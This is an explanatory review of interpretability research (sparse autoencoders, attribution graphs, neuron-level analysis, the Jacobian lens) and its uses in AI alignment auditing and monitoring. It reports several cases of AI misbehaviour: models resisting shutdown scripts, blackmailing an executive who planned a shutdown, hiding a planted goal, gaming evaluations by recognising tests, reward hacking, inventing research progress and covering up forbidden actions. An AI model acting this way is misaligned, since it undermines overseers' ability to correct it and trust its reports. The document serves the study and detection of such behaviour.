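The team applied this to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, training dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors. One of the neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team studied the 4,096-feature dictionary most closely, and one of its features responded to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of those that activated the feature, and 98% of those that activated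 it strongly. Deleting the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. No neuron matched it, and the closest one responded to a range of non-English languages. A dictionary for a second transformer, trained from a different random start, contained a very similar feature (correlation 0.91). The team picked this feature partly because Arabic script is easy to define, so it shows what an SAE can find, not what a typical feature looks like.

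*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) moved from this toy model to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The team trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. One feature in the largest dictionary responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in text in several languages and in photographs, although the SAE had been trained only on text. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its highest observed value, the model described itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the direction affects behaviour, but the setting is far outside the model's normal operating range. The dictionary also had gaps. The model could list all the London boroughs, but the team found features for only about 60% of them. Around 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never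 activated in the team's sample.

### From features to attribution graphs

A dictionary of features does not explain how one feature leads to another, because the neurons in the MLP block between two layers of SAE features mix those features together. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda developed transcoders in 2024 to address this problem. A transcoder replaces the MLP block. It has the same form as an SAE, but it learns to predict the block's output from its input. Each transcoder feature reads one direction from the residual stream and writes another, so researchers can follow the links between features directly.

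Anthropic's version, the cross-layer transcoder, lets a feature write to all later layers. For a single prompt, the researchers run the original model, record where each attention head attends, and hold those attention patterns fixed. They also add the transcoder's errors back in as separate items, so that the substitute gives the same output as the model on that prompt. With attention fixed, the effect of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

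influence of A on B = activation of A × overlap between what A writes and what B reads

Drawing these influences as arrows and deleting the weak ones gives an attribution graph.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features that promote the name of a capital to raise the score of "Austin". A weaker path runs directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses an association alongside the two-step inference. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and put in California features from another prompt, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

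The team reported that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The method holds attention fixed, so it does not explain why a head attended where it did, which is the main question in a circuit such as the one for indirect objects. Anthropic also introduced crosscoders, dictionaries trained on several layers or several models at once so that one feature can represent something they share.

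### What goes wrong with dictionaries

An SAE can't explain the parts of a model's activations that it fails to reconstruct. Replacing the activations with the reconstruction makes the model's predictions worse, though the raw rise in loss can look deceptively small. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, converted that rise into training compute and estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at a single layer usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. OpenAI reported a similar figure in 2024, finding that GPT-4 with a 16-million-feature SAE inserted performed like a model trained with about a tenth of its compute. Leo Gao, who led that work, broadly agreed with Bushnaq but wanted to judge SAEs on how well people can explain their features as well. Neel Nanda replied that the conversion is difficult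 to do properly, and guessed that SAEs could still be useful tools despite their errors. That seems right for exploring a model. The errors are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to show that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, since the mechanism could be in the part the SAE fails to reconstruct.

The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found that the 512-item dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, while the 4,096-item dictionary had three, which distinguished different kinds of base64 text. This splitting is arguably harmless, since it only adds detail, but absorption is a more serious problem. Chanin and colleagues described it in 2024 using features for the first letter of a word. A feature that seems to mean "starts with S" fails to fire on the word "short" because a separate feature for "short"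 already encodes its first letter. The sparsity penalty encourages this because it is lower when one feature is active than when two are. An auditor who relied on the general feature would miss such exceptions and would not know where they were. Matryoshka SAEs reduce the problem by making small dictionaries inside the large one reconstruct the activations on their own, so the general features have to work without the more specific ones.

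The features an SAE finds also depend on its random starting values. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only these values, and found that only about 30% of the features matched. They concluded that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the model's true features. Song and colleagues replied in the same year that the right design can make the features much more consistent, with an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features. But a consistent set of features can still be wrong about the model. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with randomised weights, which had learned nothing, and the features received automated interpretability ratings similar to those for trained models.

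Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare such results with a neuroscience experiment in which standard analysis of a brain scan found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. They ask researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives, as a statistician would. SAEs produce such results partly because text has structure of its own, and even a random network passes some of it on. A feature that fires on one particular word therefore does not show that the network has learned anything. A causal test such as the one for the Arabic feature gives better evidence than a neat label.

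By 2025 there were many competing SAE designs and little agreement on how to compare them. SAEBench, by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, evaluated more than 200 SAEs on eight measures, including absorption and how well researchers could remove one concept without disturbing others. Better reconstruction and sparsity, the quantities most earlier papers reported, did not reliably lead to better results on the practical measures. Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse on those quantities but much better at separating concepts, and this advantage grew with their size.

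Work on SAEs has continued, and in June 2026 Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) described one for whole turns of a conversation instead of single tokens. But according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), full decomposition is no longer the main aim of the company's interpretability team.

### Splitting the weights instead

Some critics think that better dictionaries will not solve the problem. An SAE captures which activations occur together, but not how the rest of the network uses them. They argue that choosing the right directions requires this information, so analysing activations alone is not enough.

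Parameter decomposition starts from the weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed it in January 2025, and several of the researchers later continued the work at Goodfire, an interpretability company. The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of components:

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

The components have to add up to the original weights, each should be as simple as possible, and the network should need only a few of them on any one input. In a 2025 version, every component is a rank-one matrix, which reads one direction and writes one direction. A small additional network estimates which components matter for the current input. Training then removes random amounts of the others and penalises any change in the output, since removing a component that is irrelevant to an input should make no difference.

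The components sum to the actual weights, so there is no second model that might differ from the original. Early tests used toy networks with known mechanisms, including the one from *Toy Models of Superposition*, and the method recovered the expected parts. Goodfire has since applied a later version, VPD, to a language model. Linsefors (2026) points out in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that VPD found fewer active components in the MLP blocks than there are neurons. If those blocks held many more mechanisms than neurons, one would expect the opposite.

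### The return to neurons

In October 2026, Cammarata's Goodfire essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* questioned the reason for building dictionaries, arguing that the field had misread its own founding examples. Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, had helped produce those examples. The car feature in *Zoom In*, spread over dog neurons, helped persuade much of the field that networks pack unrelated concepts together. The superposition account requires a later neuron to read the combination back out, but Cammarata now reports that none does. On this view, the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share.

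The essay attributes InceptionV1's confusing late layers to its architecture. Cammarata tested a version with ordinary later improvements but the same size and training data, and found 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports the opposite for AlexNet, where combinations of neurons explained the activations better than individual neurons did. Both findings could be correct, because AlexNet is also an early image network.

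The essay's main figure for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which count each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. According to Cammarata, many neurons that look polysemantic started with one meaning and extended it during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This explains why the meanings share a neuron, but whether they count as one job is partly a matter of judgement. Cammarata accepts that the percentages depend on that judgement and on how many weak activations one includes.

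Earlier estimates were much lower. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read passages with the neuron's activations marked and wrote a short explanation. It then predicted the activations on other passages from the explanation alone, and the score was how well the predictions matched. Only about a thousand neurons scored 0.8 or more. Cammarata, who started that project, says about 1.7% were interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, the tools and the standard of success have all changed since then, so the jump from 1.7% to 90% does not measure how much cleaner networks have become. OpenAI wanted a single description to cover a neuron's activity. *NeuronScope* (2026) attributes vague explanations to that requirement, and instead refines its descriptions repeatedly against the neuron's real activations.

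Goodfire's technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on November 10. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks called experts. They set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every token, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the team tested in three ways.

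- Detection: a judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- Simulation: a model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Substituting these predictions for a deleted neuron repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
- Synthesis: a model wrote new text to activate the neuron, and this text made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

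Simulation is the most convincing of these, since it measures whether the description captures what the rest of the network depends on. Detection against random text is easier, because random text is seldom related to the neuron's topic. The study describes some neurons as truly polysemantic, with more than one meaning. Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that models are readable.

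Support also came from Anthropic's fellowship programme. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. They also found that changing a model's answer to a factual question usually meant altering many neurons, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. Their 1% and Cammarata's 90% therefore measure different things. The John neuron easily passes Shone and Dunlap's test, but whether it passes Cammarata's depends on what counts as a job. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*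 points out that researchers use several criteria for whether a unit has a single meaning, and that a unit can pass one and fail another.

Some established researchers were unimpressed by the original essay. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article of October 19, reports three reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall outlook. All three responded before Goodfire and Anthropic's fellows published their November results. Cammarata told the magazine that some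 readers had taken the claims too far, and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Hilton's figure and the 90% can both be roughly right, because labelling a neuron is much easier than understanding what thousands of them do together. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by the LessWrong user inneratom-ai (2026), measures how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token if the loss is to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Nobody could follow that many by hand, even with a perfect label on every neuron. Goodfire's own test also left one always-active expert untouched. With that expert included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons instead of 7.8%. But inneratom-ai credits researchers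 at Transluce with showing in 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be both sparse and faithful, so a particular behaviour may need far fewer neurons than a whole prediction does.

Linsefors expects little superposition among MLP neurons, where interference would add too much noise, but thinks something like it occurs in the residual stream, which needs compression much more. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still treat neurons as polysemantic, but the problem they study would remain even if every unit had a clear meaning. Units communicate through the residual stream, which has too few dimensions to keep all their connections separate. Two features that are never active together can therefore appear strongly linked, and a researcher who reads the weights as a circuit diagram will find connections the model never uses.

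## What the work has done for alignment (2023 to 2026)

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company wanted interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He compared the tool he had in mind to a brain scan.

Interpretability has several uses in alignment, which require very different amounts of understanding. To rule out deception, researchers would have to account for nearly everything a model computes. An auditor who examines a model before release needs to understand less, because a lead is useful even if the auditor has to confirm it by other means. A monitor that runs while people use the model only has to recognise a particular kind of misbehaviour, but it has to do so in every conversation, using little compute. Researchers also use interpretability to find the cause after something has gone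 wrong, and sometimes to change what a model does. They have made the least progress on ruling out deception.

### Searching for a planted goal

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that Anthropic used to test auditing. One group trained a model with a secret goal. The model had learned that reward models, the programs that score answers during chatbot training, have odd biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. It catered to those biases and concealed this. Four other teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only converse with the model and did not find the goal.

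SAEs helped, but the game doesn't show how much, because the successful teams could also search the training data, which discussed the biases openly. A newer method, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), starts with two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool beat the baselines and could succeed without seeing the training data.

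The descriptions are easy to read, but the training does not explicitly reward accuracy. Anthropic still found them useful in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, where they pointed to cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. The researchers checked these cases with other methods.

### Steering vectors and evaluation awareness

Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, its misalignment evaluations gave a rate of 0%. According to Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the model had simply become much better than its predecessors at noticing when it was being evaluated. Anthropic's researchers responded with a steering vector, a direction that they add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. They computed it by comparing activations on prompts that describe a test with activations on prompts that describe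 a real user:

v = average activation on test prompts − average activation on real-user prompts

h′ = h + αv

Here h is an activation in a new conversation, and α sets the strength of the change. A negative α moves h away from the model's representation of a test.

Suppose the two averages are (2, 5, 1) and (2, 1, 4), so that v = (0, 4, −3), which has length 5 and direction (0, 0.8, −0.6). A new activation of (1, 3, 0) has a reading of 2.4 along that direction. With α = −0.5, the activation becomes (1, 1, 1.5), and the reading falls to −0.1. Researchers can also ablate the direction, which means subtracting just enough of it to bring the reading to zero.

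Subtracting the vector raised the measured rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to about 8%. This shows that the 0% was partly a product of the test, but the 8% comes from an altered model and is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves with real users. Nanda stresses how crude the method was, and says that ambitious reverse engineering contributed nothing to it.

Steering works for other behaviours too. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction largely governs whether a chat model refuses a request. Steering may not require a trained vector. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that the fixed vectors that individual neurons write to the residual stream steer open models about as well as trained methods.

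### Plain probes and sparse autoencoders

Ordinary linear probes, the simplest tool for monitoring, have also been hard to beat. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a comparison of SAEs and linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training examples. The team had expected a probe built on a few SAE features to do better on unfamiliar requests, because each feature was supposed to represent something meaningful.

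A probe that used a single SAE feature could not even fit the training examples. Probes with more features could, but they did clearly worse than a plain probe on unfamiliar requests. Training the SAE on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team reduced its work on SAEs because of these results. Nanda later concluded more narrowly that SAEs are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but do worse than probes and steering vectors when researchers already know which concept they want. This fits the auditing game, where the teams did not know what they were looking for.

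Later results on detection mostly agree. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activates them and what they write, without using labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than trained classifiers. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which an agent games its score instead of doing the task. The company reports a clear internal signal and says its probes can detect it in real time. Someone must still name the problem and collect examples of it before such a probe can be built.

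### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words an activation would make the model more likely to produce, either now or later in the text. It doesn't require a list of concepts to look for beyond the model's own vocabulary. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains the idea to general readers, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the experiments.

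A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. In this case it gives the amount by which each number in the final layer's vector would change if someone slightly changed each number in the current layer's vector. The researchers compute it for many pairs of positions, where the second position is the same as the first or later, and average over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

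readout = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

W_U is the unembedding, and norm is the model's usual rescaling step. If J left h unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

The averaging separates a general tendency to say a word from effects specific to one context. These invented numbers show how two directions affect the score of "orange".

| | Text about fruit | Text about paint | Text about maps | Average |
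|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change along direction A | +2 | +1 | +3 | +2 |
| Change along direction B | +5 | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Direction B has the largest effect in any one text, but only direction A would count as a representation of "orange". The tuned lens learns to predict the model's output, and the Anthropic team found that it tends to show the answer without the steps before it.

In one demonstration, the team told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in later layers and "seven" in still later ones. Neither number appeared in the model's output.

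The team also tested the lens by intervening. They asked the model to think of a sport, and the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered. When they replaced the "Soccer" direction with the "Rugby" one, the model answered "Rugby". They then split representations of various concepts into a part built from 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping that part put the substitute among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder at equal strength.

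The lens selects directions by their effect on what the model says, so some of this success follows from how it selects them. The experiments on silent reasoning are more informative. Swapping an unspoken intermediate step could redirect the final answer to a multi-step question, and most failures occurred when the direction for that step was only weakly active. Researchers outside Anthropic have reproduced several of the experiments on an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, using only 25 prompts for the average.

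The lens is noisy. Its readouts are mostly meaningless in about the first third of the layers, and some in the middle layers also make no sense to the researchers. It can show only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Part of the noise comes from the averaging. In its October 2026 update, Anthropic reported that some positions contribute very noisy gradients, which count as much as the good ones. An improved version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations, computes a Jacobian for each group and learns a weight for each, which in practice mostly discards the bad groups.

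### What the lens found in audits

The Anthropic team applied the lens to a scenario in which an AI assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Before Sonnet 4.5 had written anything, the readouts included "leverage" and "threat", along with "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then ablated a set of directions for words such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". The model said it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. Attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs.

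Part of this may have a more mundane explanation. Ablating the direction for a word makes the model less likely to write that word, and what a model writes in its reasoning influences what it does next. The first drop may therefore be weak evidence of what the model had recognised. The blackmail result is harder to explain this way, because roughly 50 of the unaltered runs also contained no statement about a test, and none of those led to blackmail. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds.

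The team also returned to the model from the 2025 auditing game. On ordinary prompts, including "What is 17 times 23?", the lens showed "reward" or "bias" at the start of the answer. It showed neither word in a comparison model without the planted goal, and the logit lens showed neither in the model with the goal. An auditor who didn't know what to look for would have had a good lead within minutes. But training a model intensively on one narrow subject may leave that subject active even on unrelated prompts, and a goal that arose by accident in ordinary training could produce a much weaker signal.

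*Verbalizable Representations* does not claim that monitoring with the lens is sufficient. Well-practised computations can bypass the representations it reads, and misbehaviour that training has reinforced often enough might too. This is much more modest than Amodei's goal for 2027, which is less than a month away.

### Finding causes and changing behaviour

Internal evidence can help most when a model's behaviour has several plausible explanations. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.5, a tester gave the model fabricated search results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported invented research progress instead. Judging by its behaviour alone, it could have been trying to protect the company. But the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" at the fabricated results, which suggests that the model took them for a prompt injection, planted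 text meant to manipulate it. This explains why it left the results out, but not why it invented research progress.

Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behaviour without access to its internals. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, recorded in July 2025, Nanda described an investigation of models that interfered with a shutdown script while solving maths problems. His team read the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write before answering, and found that the models were trying to finish the assigned task. To test this, the team changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, and the models stopped resisting.

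Interpretability has also suggested a new way of training. If a model reasons silently with representations of things it might say, then training what it says when interrupted might also change how it behaves when it isn't. The Anthropic team took unfinished task transcripts, added a question asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect, and trained it only on the reflections, which were grounded in the company's written principles. They never asked for reflections in the tests, which scored the model from 0 (open admission) to 1 (active deception).

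| Test | Before training | After training | After training, with ethics-related directions ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on a software bug that an agent had fabricated | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Playing a role with a hidden instruction to deceive | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

In the first test, ablation removed nearly all of the improvement and left the untrained model's score unchanged, so the trained concepts seem responsible for the improvement. The second test's result is less clear, because ablation also made the untrained model worse, raising its score from 0.38 to 0.48.

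Removing knowledge has gone less well. "Unlearning" methods are supposed to make a model forget hazardous information, but Shone and Dunlap found that most methods they tested appear to hide it instead. Nanda had made a similar complaint to Wiblin and proposed renaming the field "knowledge suppression". The difference matters for models with public weights, because someone with full control of a model can undo suppression fairly easily.

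### The dispute over what to aim for

In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the ambitious programme of reverse-engineering neural networks rests on a mistake. They see a large network as a complex system, like the weather or a brain, whose behaviour emerges from a huge number of weak interactions. On this view, there may be no short explanation of the network in terms of its parts, however good the tools become. They would start from large-scale patterns of activation and work down. The success of probes and steering vectors supports their choice of tools, since these methods use such patterns without tracing circuits, but it doesn't settle whether circuits can be understood.

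Nanda reached a similar practical position by different reasoning. He told Wiblin that he no longer expected interpretability alone to establish that a model isn't deceptive, and that no other single method would either. He wants moderately reliable detection, combined with other safeguards that have different gaps. Wiblin pointed out that if researchers understood 90% of a model, the deception could be in the other 10%. Barez and colleagues likewise list false confidence from partial understanding among the field's risks.

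On December 1, 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the DeepMind team had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to what they called pragmatic interpretability. They start with a goal that matters for safety, then look for a proxy task, something researchers can measure on today's models that tracks the goal. If the goal is to stop future models from recognising tests, a proxy task might be to suppress evaluation awareness in a current model. Nanda still sees a place for curiosity-driven research, but he wants a check after about two weeks on whether it has produced anything true and useful. He says his team learned little about SAEs in the first half of 2024, when it was improving their reconstruction scores, and much more once it asked what SAEs could do.

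Leo Gao of OpenAI, whose team trained the weight-sparse transformers, defended the ambitious aim in a reply that same month. He argued that circuits have been getting simpler and more faithful, and that this is measurable progress in its own right. He also expects a real understanding of networks to help with unanticipated problems. Other critics object to the incentives that the pragmatic approach creates, because slow and expensive work on a model's internals has to compete with methods that ignore them. They argue that the projects that survive will be the ones that improved the score, whether or not anyone understands the model better. Some add that major scientific discoveries have rarely begun with a plan for their use.

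The Sonnet 4.5 audit is strong evidence for the pragmatic side, because a simple method fixed an urgent problem in a company's safety tests. But the researchers could build that vector only because they already suspected evaluation awareness. Gao's case is strongest for failures that nobody has thought of, because there is no proxy task for them.

Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved in the pragmatic direction. In its December 3, 2026 update, Lindsey writes that the team will focus on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while continuing basic research on how models think and generalise. One reason is the growing number of incidents to investigate, including Claude's intrusions into real computer systems and attempts by AI models to cover up forbidden actions. Explaining these incidents to the public often requires knowing what a model was representing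 when it acted.

The more pressing reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Developers rely heavily on reading chains of thought to catch misbehaviour, a method Nanda called convenient but fragile in 2025. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.
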